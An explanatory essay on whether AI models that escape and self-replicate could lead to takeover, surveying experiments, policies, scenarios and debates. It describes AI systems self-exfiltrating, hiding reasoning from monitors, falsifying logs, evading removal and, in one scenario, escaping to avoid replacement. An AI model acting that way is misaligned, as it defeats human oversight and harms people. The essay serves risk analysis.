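# Rogue replication of escaped AI models, and whether it leads to takeover

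## What rogue replication is and what it requires

Rogue replication is the spread of an AI model across computers that its developer does not control, with copies of the model making further copies without human direction. Researchers have discussed the possibility since 2023, mostly as one way people might lose control of AI. They disagree about whether a model that escaped and survived would go on to gain power or remain a nuisance, like a computer virus that nobody manages to eradicate.

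In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that in a year, or even sooner, an AI might take over the whole internet with "a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked devices acting together). Anthropic followed in October with experiments on cheap household devices, and Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) collected the reactions. Ciaran Martin, who once led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought the chance of models spreading on their own was above zero but well below certainty. These remarks are all about whether replicators will spread and last. A further argument is needed to show that a botnet nobody can remove would lead to AI systems controlling the world.

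### Weights, inference and copies

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which hold everything that training has produced. To run the model, a computer loads the weights into memory and uses them to calculate an output from the text it receives, a process called inference. The software for inference is ordinary and much of it is free, so anyone who has the weights and a big enough computer can run the model without the developer's servers or permission. The developer cannot revoke a copy stored on someone else's disk.

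The hardware needed to run a model varies a good deal. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by the safety group Palisade Research on open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. One of these has weights of about 119 gigabytes and runs on two Nvidia H100 data-center chips, which rent for $5 to $8 an hour. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one such chip.) A smaller model in the same tests needs a single older chip at $1 to $2 an hour. The most capable models may need far more hardware.

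Weights by themselves only turn text into text. To act, a model needs a harness (also called scaffolding), a program that carries out the model's written decision on a computer, adds the result to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A model that copies itself therefore has to copy its weights, its harness and the prompt with its instructions, and get inference software running on the new machine. Air and colleagues point out that the new copy then has no external dependencies. Here, a copy is one running instance of the model, and a replicator is a model, with its surrounding software, that makes more running copies of itself without human help.

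In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied internet worms since the early 2000s, says "self-replicating" is something of a misnomer for what Anthropic described, because the design splits one model across several weak devices. He expects a real AI botnet to put a small coordinating program on each machine instead of a whole model. His objection is fair, and it matters when counting infected devices, since a thousand hijacked television boxes might amount to only a few dozen copies, or fewer. It matters less when judging the AI's power, which depends on how many working instances are running and whether anyone can stop them.

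### How a model gets loose

Weights can end up outside their developer's control in four ways. Exfiltration means moving them out of their owner's systems without permission, and self-exfiltration is exfiltration by the model itself. In the table below, a misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend.

| Way out | Who moves the weights | Does getting out require a misaligned model? | How replication could then start |
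|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Intruders or insiders | No | The thieves launch the model to spread, or it breaks away from them |
| Leak | Someone with legitimate access, through carelessness or on purpose | No | Whoever picks up the file launches it, or the model breaks away from its new user |
| Self-exfiltration | The model | Yes, unless a person told it to | The model carries on by itself |
| Open release, then deliberate launch | The developer publishes them and anyone downloads them | No | A person starts a copy with instructions to spread |

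So only one of the four normally depends on a model with aims of its own. The others need only a person with bad or merely foolish intentions. Once that person has the weights, the model's training to refuse harmful requests is a weak obstacle, because a little further training (fine-tuning) can undo it. Chris Canal, who runs the model-testing company EquiStamp, told Engadget that "basically any strategy you Google for removing safeguards from a model works".

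Air and colleagues likewise distinguish worms that people deploy on purpose from agents that replicate on their own initiative, and they think the agents face extra barriers. A frontier model acting alone would have to get its weights out, or rebuild something like them, and then find hardware that can run them. It might make this easier by spreading a smaller model instead, but that model would be a different and probably weaker system.

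How a model escapes also bears on what it does afterwards. A gang that launches a replicator to steal cryptocurrency gives it a reason to spread but no apparent reason to seek control over humanity. A model that exfiltrated itself, by contrast, has already acted against its owners. Human-launched routes therefore make it more likely that replicators will exist, but they are little evidence of what those replicators would try to do. The distinction can blur, since a worm that obeys its makers at first may later escape their control.

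Reaching the internet matters less than any of these. If a model gets into outside systems during a test, as happened in the incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026, it has not escaped in the relevant sense as long as its weights remain on the company's servers.

### Agents that run on a company's model

An agent can also spread without copying any model weights. Its harness, instructions and notes are a few text files, and for every decision it sends a request over the internet to a model that a company hosts. Getting such an agent to start spreading would be much easier, because the new server needs no special chips and the text files take about a second to copy, whereas a large model's weights take up a hundred gigabytes or more.

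They would also be much easier to stop, because every request passes through the company, which can close the account and stop every copy that relies on it. Human thieves have already been cut off in a similar way. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), a botnet with leaked credentials made millions of calls to hosted models in roughly 24 hours, until someone revoked the credentials. In the worst thefts of this kind, the bill reached $1 million before the abuse stopped. There is an underground market in stolen access, where an agent that was cut off might buy more. It might also switch to an open-weight model and run that on its own machines, which would make it a replicator with its own weights. The company could no longer shut it down, and defenders would have to find and disable every copy.

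### The replication cycle

Most later work builds on the concept of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), the ability to acquire resources, copy oneself and adjust to obstacles without human control. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) traces the concept to a July 2023 report by ARC Evals, the non-profit now called METR. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) defines a system as capable of ARA to the extent that it can, by itself, make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime; turn money or other resources into computing power; install its weights and scaffolding on new systems and improve itself; and notice when a strategy is failing and try another.

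Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escape off that list. They wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk after a model's weights had been stolen or leaked. Showing that a model fell short of ARA would provide some assurance even if the developer's security failed. If the model passed the threshold, the developer would lose that assurance and would have to consider what thousands or millions of copies might do over years of running.

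The paper's test results are now out of date. It tested four agents, built from GPT-4 and an early Claude, on twelve tasks that ranged from finding a password in a file system to phishing a particular student, who had consented. The agents managed only the easiest tasks, and the paper concluded that they were far from capable of ARA. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the safeguard thresholds in 2026, while OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up releases. In 2024, METR described rogue replication as a threat in its own right.

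ARA is a list of abilities. In use, they would form a cycle:

1. Reach a machine. The replicator either pays a provider for computing power (rented compute, whether or not it came by the money honestly) or takes over machines whose owners have not agreed (hijacked compute).
2. Start inference there. It installs the software, loads the weights and checks that the new copy works. Air and colleagues count a replication as successful only once the copy responds to requests.
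3. Obtain money or more machines. On rented compute the copy has to cover its bills. On hijacked compute it has to find further machines that it can break into.
4. Copy. It sends the weights, harness and instructions onward. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic's October report, note that it could also download the weights afresh from a public site, if the model is an open one.
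5. Avoid removal. Owners, hosting companies and police will delete the copies they find, and enough copies have to last long enough to complete the other steps.

RepliBench, a set of replication tests from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), divides the problem in a similar way, with separate groups of tasks for obtaining computing power, replicating onto it and keeping access to it. The institute warns that an agent could pass every part and still fail at the whole. One reason is that the risk of failure grows with each added step. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten at each of five steps gets through all five in a row only about 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). But a copy that fails can usually try again, so it may eventually succeed even if each attempt is unlikely to work.

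Whether the population of copies grows depends on how many successors each copy leaves, on average, before defenders remove it. The population grows if the average is above one, holds steady at exactly one, and shrinks below one, however clever the individual copies are. The removal rate, the share of running copies that defenders eliminate each day, therefore matters as much as the speed of copying. Adaptation also matters, because defenders learn. Mirai, a botnet of routers and cameras that caused large internet outages in 2016, could run on several kinds of device, but Bailey observes that each new chip design required human work. A replicator with ARA would do that work itself.

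No self-sustaining population of this kind seems to have been publicly reported by late November 2026. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, an article on the Palisade tests of May, reports that the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly knew of nobody who had done such a thing in the wild with locally run models. In October Anthropic said that no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" existed, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*. A search of news from 1 November, with results running to 21 November, found no report of one either. The closest case was Google's finding that attackers had let AI agents write and launch exploits with no human in the loop, but human groups had set up those operations and stood to profit from them. All this evidence depends on what gets reported,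 and a small population that paid its bills and bothered no one could go unreported.

### Damage and takeover

Takeover means that AI systems gain control over humanity's future and people cannot reverse it. This excludes control that people can reverse, and lasting harm that doesn't give AI systems control over humanity's future.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes catastrophic risks, which affect roughly a tenth of the world's population or more but allow eventual recovery, from existential risks, which do not allow recovery. The Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, was catastrophic in this sense. The paper classes the permanent disempowerment of humanity as existential, and takeover belongs in the same category. Replicators that emptied bank accounts and shut down hospitals across a continent would be a catastrophe, perhaps the worst of the century, but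 people could still rebuild.

Permanence without control also falls short of takeover. The Mirai botnet knocked Amazon, Reddit and PayPal offline for many users, but the criminals behind it gained no say over how anyone was governed. A botnet a hundred times larger and impossible to eradicate would be a permanent nuisance for internet users, like spam, but it still wouldn't give its operators the power to govern.

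Human extinction is hard to classify as takeover because it could happen without any AI system ever holding power over people. Kinniment and colleagues feared, among other things, that large numbers of copies might improve their abilities in areas such as bioweapons design. A pathogen that killed everyone would be irreversible, and it would count as existential on Grey and Segerie's scale. Whether it would also count as takeover depends on whether AI systems remained to run what was left. An attack like this might need only a few copies and one success, whereas control requires holding resources for years against people who are trying to take them back.

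## The case that survival in the wild leads to takeover

People who expect an escaped model to lead to takeover give two reasons. Some argue that if nobody can remove the copies, they will evolve, and the variants that spread best will be those that put their own survival first. Others imagine one very capable model that escapes, stays hidden and deliberately works towards control.

### The point-of-no-return argument

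The evolutionary argument has circulated among AI safety researchers since 2024. It doesn't need a model that breaks out by itself, because it starts from an open release or a leak. Set out as premises, it goes like this:

1. A model capable of ARA becomes public. People share the weights over file-sharing networks, and from then on nobody can delete every copy of the file.
2. Someone launches it as a replicator. This takes little skill once the weights are public, so one willing person anywhere is enough.
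3. Each running copy earns more than its computing power costs and spends the surplus on further copies. Their number grows exponentially until something limits it.
4. Defenders cannot remove them all, because the copies hide and resist shutdown, and a single survivor can start the spread again.
5. Selection acts on the copies. Those that hide, earn and spread best leave the most successors, so the population becomes more capable and more intent on preserving itself.
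6. Such a population competes with people for energy, space and other resources, and in the long run it wins.

Premise 3 requires copies to earn more than they spend. If a chip rents for $1 an hour and a copy earns $1 an hour, the copy survives but never reproduces. If it earns $1.10 an hour, it needs 70 days to save the $168 that a second copy's first week of chip rental will cost. At $2 an hour it needs only a week, and then both copies can save for more.

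Proponents defend premise 4 by pointing out how hard a complete clean-up would be. Restarting every machine at every cloud company wouldn't be enough, since a copy could lie dormant on a home computer, or somebody could download the weights and launch them again. Switching off the internet would halt food deliveries to cities. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, makes a similar point in Boston 25 News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). He imagines a model that arranges to run on outside hardware, where the people paying for the machines may not know it is there. "They can't unplug you," he says. He adds that the model could then hack more hardware or obtain money such as Bitcoin.

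The argument's proponents concede that the earliest replicators may be easy to stop because they aren't very capable. They place the point of no return at full adaptation, when a model can hide and resist shutdown. For example, it could retrain itself slightly so that its weights no longer match the digital fingerprint defenders are searching for. In 2024, one proponent estimated, from personal judgement rather than calculation, a 60% chance that this stage would set off a gradual, irreversible loss of control.

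The argument needs premise 5 to get from persistence to power, because premises 1 to 4 lead only to a permanent nuisance. The phrase "point of no return" tends to obscure this, since people who can no longer get rid of the replicators haven't yet lost control of anything else.

Selection might change the copies' goals even if nobody designs a disobedient replicator and no copy seeks power. Suppose people launch 1,000 copies to earn money, and 999 of them send half their surplus to their owners. Through some accident of retraining, the remaining one keeps all its surplus and spends it on new copies, so its line doubles twice as fast. After 20 doublings, that line has about a million members, roughly as many as the other 999 lines combined.

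Provided that copies differ and pass their differences on, this argument gives good reason to expect replicators that ignore their owners, but weaker reason to expect replicators that take control. Selection favors whatever spreads, and copies that stay hidden may spread better than copies that challenge a state. Proponents themselves expect some variants to pretend to be inactive when defenders look for them. To take control, the population would have to outgrow its hiding places and compete for power stations and land, and being good at evading hosting companies doesn't obviously prepare it for that.

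### An escaped model with a plan

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want the world to stop building ever smarter AI, makes its case without evolution. Its middle chapters tell the story of an AI called Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company named Galvanic trains Sable and sets it to work overnight on hard mathematical problems, using 200,000 GPUs (the chips that run AI models). During the night, Sable recognizes that it could accomplish more without its restraints. The table follows the plot from there, and its last column lists the abilities Sable is assumed to have at each step.

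| Stage | What happens | What Sable must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Sable's reasoning shifts into a form that Galvanic's monitors cannot read. It repeats chosen thoughts so that the next round of training will reinforce them | Predict how training will change it, and steer the result |
| Escape | Instances at corporate customers begin to coordinate and steal the eight-terabyte weight file | Act as one across separate networks; get past a leading AI company's security |
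| Independence | Sable obtains 2,000 GPUs through theft, fraud, blackmail or diverted capacity. An unmonitored instance there directs all the others | Commit serious crimes without anyone tracing them |
| Reach | It swaps the weights of Galvanic's next product, Sable-mini, for its own design, and Galvanic releases the product to the public | Design a model that serves its aims; falsify the company's logs |
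| Resources | For two months it befriends lonely people, takes freelance jobs, sways lobbyists and equips criminals | Manipulate very many people at once |
| Rivals | It corrupts other companies' training runs and plants flaws in their chips | Break into competitors and their suppliers |
| Plague | A specialist version designs a virus that gives people cancer, and patients need AI to work out their cures | Design a working pathogen and get people to release it |
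| Replacement | Robots take over the jobs of the dead | Run factories and infrastructure through machines |
| Superintelligence | Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable comes to understand its own workings and redesigns itself | Solve a research problem that had defeated its makers |

Not much of this happens in the wild. The 2,000 GPUs that Sable controls outside Galvanic are 1% of what it used on its first night. It reaches the public through a product that Galvanic releases, and during the plague people devote every GPU in the world to running that product. A replicator living on hijacked television boxes would have none of these advantages. Escape does give Sable a valuable place to plan unobserved, but the story gives much more support to the claim that escape combined with wide commercial use leads to power than to the claim that survival alone does.

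Sable also begins with abilities that ordinary language models lack. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes to a 40-minute video version of the story, lists long-term memory, reasoning in strings of numbers instead of words, and a "parallel scaling law" that lets Sable think better the more machines it runs on. The video drops all three. Its Sable runs as many separate copies and retrains itself, and its makers argue that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough to create the danger. That may well be right, but a retelling can't establish it. Separate copies that share no memory have to send messages to agree on a plan, and defenders can intercept those messages.

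Yudkowsky and Soares predict the story's ending, but not its plot. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, they explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version of events, and that Sable could plausibly have become superintelligent almost at once. They compare the situation to playing chess against the program Stockfish, where you can tell that you will lose without knowing which moves it will make.

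Objections to the plague or the robots therefore do little to weaken their case, which depends far more on how capable the escaped model is. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, from If Anyone Builds It, puts the point of no return at Galvanic's decision to carry on despite warning signs, because it is too late once a superhumanly smart AI with alien preferences has escaped. That is earlier than in the evolutionary argument, and for a different reason. Their AI wins because it is much smarter than its opponents, and it would presumably win from inside the company too. We can infer little from this about a replicator with the skills of a good human hacker.

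The two arguments also make conflicting assumptions about whether copies change. Sable decides against improving itself by further training because that would alter its goals, and it wants all its copies to keep the same ones. Premise 5 requires copies to change, including some changes in their goals. Thousands of competing strains would struggle to carry out a three-year conspiracy, while selection would have little effect on a population that stays uniform. Both scenarios could still happen, perhaps with different models at different times, but evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other.

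### A million copies by early 2027

Alvin Ånestrand's *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025) involves weaker models and many more of them. It builds on an existing scenario, AI 2027, in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, leads a race to superintelligence, but departs from it starting in mid-2026. In early 2026 someone develops the first model able to replicate across rented servers without human control. About six months later a capable enough model becomes open-source, and people launch it, some carelessly and some on purpose, often with cryptocurrency to get it started.

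By November 2026 about 100,000 copies are running. About 70% of them exist to make money, 20% wage cyberwar for states, 7% pursue miscellaneous goals, and 3%, or around 3,000 copies, set out to do harm. Governments can't eliminate them all without closing most of the world's data centers, so they go after the most harmful ones first.

The population reaches a million by April 2027, which implies that it doubles every six or seven weeks. China steals OpenBrain's Agent-2 in February, the United States deploys the same model for cyberwar, and people at a company hosting it extract the weights and sell access. Rogue copies of Agent-2 soon replace most of the older replicators. A terrorist group then uses a small cluster of Agent-2 copies to begin work on a biological weapon. By mid-2027 there are 1.7 million rogue copies, and in August an engineered pandemic breaks out, which may have come from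 the terrorists or from careless research. Growth slows because the models are so big. Ånestrand told a reader in the comments on *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline* that copies of Agent-2 need too much hardware for the population to exceed a few million.

None of those copies comes close to taking over. The danger of takeover comes in October 2027, when Agent-4, a far more capable model, escapes from OpenBrain after learning that the company plans to replace it with a safer one. It spreads rapidly and starts building a successor, Agent-5. The United States and China respond by jointly developing an aligned superintelligence, along with secure hardware that denies rogue models computing power. Agent-5 has fewer resources but could still do terrible damage, so it gets territory in space under a deal. In this ending, people permanently give up part of the future to an AI, but not all of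 it.

The scenario's details make it hard to use as support for premise 5. The replicators improve mainly when a better model leaks from a leading company. Defenders select against dangerous replicators by concentrating on the destructive group, which stays small even though copies from other groups keep drifting into it. The million copies in Ånestrand's scenario do a lot of harm, but the constant trouble they cause also gives governments practice and creates the political will for the cooperation that later contains Agent-5.

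The scenario's dates have proved inaccurate. In the Timeline, about 100,000 copies were running by late November 2026, but by then there was still no public report of a self-sustaining population. The scenario also has thousands of copies attacking power grids and water plants while governments assemble teams to hunt them, and it is hard to see how that could have escaped notice.

Ånestrand was closer to right about what models could do. In October 2026, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns*, Anthropic found that GLM-5.2 and stronger language models could replicate from start to finish on a simplified test network with some security measures removed. Models with 30 billion or fewer parameters (learned numbers) could do many of the separate tasks but could not reliably complete the whole process. Anthropic projected that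 these smaller models might do so by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

The Timeline was at least several months early. This is little evidence about where replication leads, but it is some evidence against the idea that a wave follows quickly once models can copy themselves. Palisade's open-weight models were already copying themselves between test machines in May. Since then, either nobody has tried hard to launch a replicator on the real internet, or people have tried and the copies have died out.

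### Where other scenarios find the power

Shortly before publishing the Timeline, Ånestrand compared four other escape stories in *What if Agent 4 breaks out*, and described the models that go rogue in mid-2026 as "too dumb to be a major concern". The comparison is useful because the takeovers in these stories have different causes.

The stories *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* and *Scale Was All We Needed, At First* don't rely on a slow build-up in the wild. In the first, an AI called U3 escapes undetected but keeps improving mainly inside the company that built it, where computing power is plentiful. It then releases engineered pathogens in 30 cities and offers the survivors vaccines in return for surrender. In the second, the AI escapes in full view and within days is presenting demands to the American president.

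*It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World* does rely on growth in the wild, so it comes closest to describing a takeover by a replicator. Its AI, Clippy, raises money through a cryptocurrency scheme and exploits a flaw in Linux, a widely used operating system, to seize a billion devices. It uses them to train itself into something much stronger. An attempt to lock down the internet mostly hurts law-abiding companies, and humanity is gone within a month. The scenario requires a billion scattered devices to work as a training cluster, which is far harder than using them to run copies of a finished model.

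In *AI and Leviathan*, weak models also escape, but they are closer to a nuisance. They behave like intelligent malware, countries wall off their parts of the internet, and the replicators become one of several causes of upheaval. Careless engineers later create superintelligence.

Ånestrand observes that the fastest takeovers depend on strong assumptions about how quickly AI improves and how well it can act in the physical world. Both U3 and Clippy have advanced robotics available when they try to take over. A replicator that could copy itself perfectly, but could not get smarter and had no robots or human followers, would not reach takeover in any of these scenarios.

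### Amodei's warning

The most prominent recent botnet warning came from Anthropic's chief executive in September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was reacting to an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. He was struck by how the agents had worked as a devoted collective, with some sacrificing themselves for the group's success. He worried that in 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a similarly misaligned swarm with greater abilities could be capable of taking over the internet.

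Amodei says the damage could be hundreds of billions of dollars. This would make it one of the most expensive disasters ever, though less than 1% of annual world output. He adds that the damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails. The essay lists losing control of AI systems among the technology's risks, but the botnet warning is about damage to the internet and its cost. It doesn't describe AI systems governing people or how a botnet might lead to that.

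It is also a statement about what a swarm might be able to do, which Amodei presents as a worry. Even so, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reported that security experts doubted such a botnet was feasible. The Korea Times described Anthropic's October experiments as apparently the first attempt to spell out how it might happen. Those experiments could strengthen premise 4, but they barely affect the support for premise 5.

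Amodei's remedy is for AI companies to slow the rate at which their models improve, starting with outside evaluators inside each company, followed by agreements among democracies and then worldwide. This could make takeover more likely if escaped models, which would not be party to those agreements, kept improving. An escaped model probably falls further behind every month while companies keep improving their models quickly. If companies slow down to make AI safer, a population of escaped models that can't be removed and can improve itself at all gains time to catch up. Some researchers who otherwise doubt that rogue replication is a serious threat worry most about this possibility.

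## The case that escaped models stay a contained nuisance, and the views in between

Some researchers who take loss of control seriously don't expect escaped models to cause it. They accept that models might escape, and several accept that a few copies might survive permanently. But they doubt that escaped models could grow stronger relative to the companies and governments hunting them, which premises 5 and 6 of the evolutionary argument require.

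### Hunted and short of computing power

The main reply to the evolutionary argument, made in 2024, is that a replicator has to improve as quickly as the models at leading AI companies while also finding new machines, hiding from the people trying to remove it and replacing the copies they delete. The companies' models have far more computing power, and nobody is trying to remove them. A replicator that falls behind keeps roughly the abilities it escaped with, while defenders get better tools every few months.

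If one company had 1,000 times as much computing power as all the escaped copies put together, a training run that takes the company a month would take the copies about 83 years, and chips used for training can't earn money. Better methods would shorten this, and a replicator that was good enough at hacking could instead steal each new model from the company that trained it. But it would have to break into well-defended computers repeatedly, and it would still never get ahead of the companies it stole from.

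Growth also makes a replicator easier to find. A few copies that spend hundreds of dollars a month look like any other small customer, but a population that spends millions looks like organized crime, which police and banks have ways of detecting. Skeptics think it would be hard to stop replicators from earning money through crime but fairly easy to stop them from spending it on chips. Others in the 2024 discussion disagreed, and one of them had just rented three servers with eight H100 chips each without an identity check.

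Large models would be harder to hide. One participant considered a hypothetical model with 10 terabytes of weights, spread over 20 such servers. At $5 to $8 an hour for two chips, renting the servers would cost roughly $10,000 to $15,000 a day, although an installation of that size could do many jobs at once.

Skeptics also think selection improves a model slowly, because it depends on accidental changes, whereas engineers can make deliberate ones. A proponent answered that replicators wouldn't have to rely on selection, because they could adopt the methods the open-source community keeps finding to make models smaller and cheaper to run. This makes it easier to explain how replicators would improve, but defenders can use the same methods, so replicators gain no obvious lead.

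If operating after an escape is this hard, a misaligned model may do better by staying where it is. Companies and governments will install millions of copies of AI models, and will give some of them work as sensitive as designing the next generation of AI. A misaligned model in such a job has computing power, legitimate access and the trust of the people around it. Skeptics therefore think models that subvert important institutions from within are the greater danger. The story of Sable supports them on this point, since Sable gains most of its reach through a product the public chooses to use.

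They agree that the escape of a superintelligence would be terrible, since an AI far more capable than any person could evade its pursuers and keep improving. Their reassurance covers only models of roughly human or slightly superhuman ability, so it doesn't apply to the scenario Yudkowsky and Soares describe, in which the escaped AI is much smarter than its opponents.

Part of this dispute is about the purpose of ARA, which Kinniment and colleagues meant as a threshold. Skeptics complain that people later mistook it for a prediction. They expect a considerable gap between ARA and a serious bid for power, because renting and paying for a server takes a decent software engineer, while a bid for power would take expert or superhuman hacking. One researcher who found the threat only moderately convincing still defended the test, arguing that a model that fails it probably can't do much harm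 by itself. The researcher added that a model that passes needs only a moderate ability to improve itself before the situation becomes frightening. But a model that fails can still do harm inside a company that gives it broad access with few controls.

### What happens if the companies slow down

So far the skeptics have assumed that the leading companies keep advancing. In response to the worry about a slowdown, they argue that a world able to pause AI development could also hold back replicators. One of them compared replicators to North Korea's weapons program during an arms race between the United States and China. The program is dangerous, but it falls further behind the two big powers as they advance, and if they found the will to stop racing, they could deal with North Korea too.

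This probably underrates the difficulty. Unlike an AI company, a replicator has no offices, employees or known address. One researcher guessed that quite powerful models in the wild would make a serious attempt at slowing AI development about 20% less likely to work, so an even chance would become a 40% chance. But controls on chips strict enough to enforce a pause would also hinder replicators, which need similar chips to train anything better. Small models on hijacked televisions might survive such controls, but they would struggle to train successors.

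### The argument as it stood in August 2026

In August 2026, after experimenters had built worms driven by small open-weight models, another skeptic updated the case. Replicators might surpass the leading companies and then take over, or they might just keep improving, which would make it unsafe for anyone else to pause.

The skeptic thought the first outcome unlikely because the companies already use a double-digit percentage of the world's AI computing power, may use more than half within a few years, and pay less per unit because of their scale. Even if a leading model escaped with its weights, millions or billions of copies of similar models would already be at work, many of them on computer security. The escaped model might keep control of a small cluster and fine-tune itself there. Its main advantage would be its willingness to commit crimes, but human criminals who use AI have that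 advantage too, so society needs the same defenses either way.

The second worry is weaker if people can remove most replicators when necessary. The strongest models run efficiently only on specialized chips, which are valuable enough that their owners watch them closely. If a replicator openly seized a data center, the owner could switch everything off and reset the machines. A stealthy replicator might use 1% of a data center's capacity and falsify the monitoring data, but it would have to stay small to avoid detection.

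The skeptic predicted that rogue agents would never hold more than 1% of the world's AI inference compute at one time, would not advance the frontier of model capabilities, and would not increase existential risk. These predictions are personal judgements, and 1% would still be a lot of compute. If the world had ten million H100-equivalents running models, 1% would be 100,000, enough for 50,000 copies of a model that needs two chips. That many copies could commit an enormous amount of fraud and extortion while remaining far less capable than the AI companies.

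The skeptic made two exceptions to this forecast. First, companies might neglect their own security. The skeptic saw a bad sign in the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which happened because the computers used for training were carelessly isolated. Second, governments might forbid companies to deploy their best models. Replicators would then face weaker defenders and could take over much of the economy. A slowdown could avoid this second problem by delaying the training of new models while leaving the best existing ones available for defense.

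Several objections concern cost. A worm on hijacked compute pays for neither chips nor electricity, so bulk discounts don't matter to it, while its opponents pay for every scan and repair. The skeptic replied that as computing power becomes more valuable, owners will notice when some goes missing. This is plausible for data centers but much less so for an old computer in a hospital. A security practitioner in the same discussion estimated that at least two in three companies could not withstand a targeted attack by a moderately skilled intruder for more than a few weeks. The practitioner's clients often call during an attack, which could bias the estimate, but the estimate already allows for that. Ready-made scripts are enough to break into many of these networks, so an attacker doesn't need a leading model.

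A worm also doesn't have to match the best models at everything. It only has to break in, copy itself and hide. The skeptic answered that these skills matter only relative to the defense, and that a weaker model won't get into a system once one leading model has attacked it repeatedly and another has repaired each hole. This is persuasive for systems that people maintain. Neglected machines will probably stay open to small replicators for years, but infecting them falls far short of controlling humanity's future. One expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* called the kind of system tested in recent experiments "more a worm with a planner attached".

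Other critics imagined a more capable escaped model that might seize as many data centers as it could and threaten to wreck them if anyone tried to shut it down. Meanwhile, it would train a small model with the same hacking skills and hide copies of it in many places. The skeptic thought this would take extraordinary ability, since companies keep copies of their weights offline and could restart their defenses. But the skeptic's argument was mainly about models behind the frontier, and the skeptic conceded that a model still in training, and better than every other model in the world, might capture its own company's chips, then most others, and then bargain with governments.

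Given that concession, the case is still strong for leaked and open-weight models, the most likely starting point for replicators that people launch. It is much less reassuring about the best model inside a leading company, whose escape would be a standard takeover scenario in which the ability to replicate helps.

The skeptic thought that replicators might even reduce existential risk. They would show the public what misaligned AI looks like, give governments practice against a nonhuman adversary and encourage stricter checks across the internet, while doing damage that was at most catastrophic, not existential. A critic objected that a good warning is dramatic and does little damage, whereas replicators could do serious damage as a background nuisance that people get used to. People have got used to spam and ransomware, so the objection has some force. In Ånestrand's scenario, replicators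 do prompt governments to cooperate, but only after attacks on power grids and water plants.

### Hard to eliminate, unlikely to dominate

Some people take a middle view and expect replicators to survive but not to take over. One researcher argued in 2024 that models with roughly human-level ability might be very hard to shut down completely, even with a concerted worldwide effort.

The case depends on how many chips are already untracked. Shops sell gaming chips that can run AI models, and many suppliers sell or rent data-center chips with minimal checks. A replicator with money could pay people to buy hardware in shops, take deliveries through intermediaries or set up a fake AI startup. It could place the machines with hosting companies that ask few questions, or in ordinary office buildings, since inference doesn't need much electricity. If it operated as dozens or hundreds of separate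 cells, each with its own security, discovering one wouldn't expose the rest. Governments have found insurgent groups and hacker networks very hard to eliminate for similar reasons.

The researcher did not expect such groups to hold even 5% of the world's AI chips. Governments and companies could shut them out of most of the supply, and their position would worsen as factories and sellers handled newer chips more carefully. Takeover, or even significant damage, would probably require much greater abilities, far more resources, or models that people had already put into key parts of the military. The researcher accepted something close to premise 4 but didn't think fairly dumb self-replicating agents deserved to be a main concern.

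Governments might also not try very hard to remove replicators. Another participant was only about 60% confident that humanity would respond cautiously and hunt down autonomous AIs. This person knew of no law in any country against an autonomous AI that otherwise obeyed the law. A clean-up would need dozens of governments to agree, or one government willing to attack computers in other countries. And if the replicators mostly left others alone, like a lot of small companies, people who called for drastic action would have little harm to point to. This makes the constant pursuit in the skeptics' argument less likely. It also suggests a mild outcome, because governments would be tolerating replicators that did little damage, though a tolerated population has more time to grow and change.

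Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, expects the internet to become "a complex ecology full of attacker and defender AI agents". In an ecology, the attackers neither disappear nor take everything, and their numbers depend on what the defenders do. *Personality Self-Replicators* applies a similar view to agents that copy only their text files and rely on models running elsewhere. It considers them unlikely to threaten humanity's existence but expects them to cause harm like that of computer viruses and be similarly hard to shut down. Evolution could make the problem escalate quickly once it began. This combines the nuisance view with something like premise 5, in that selection can make replicators much more troublesome without leading to takeover.

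In October 2026, Anthropic also thought that replicators would last. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes the company's researchers as advising people to make systems harder to infect but also to prepare for a world where replicators are "here to stay". The researchers weren't sure what form replicators would take. The possibilities included a slow "digital slime mold" spread over poorly secured devices, a strong hacking model that rapidly breaches data centers, and a model that scams people out of computing credits.

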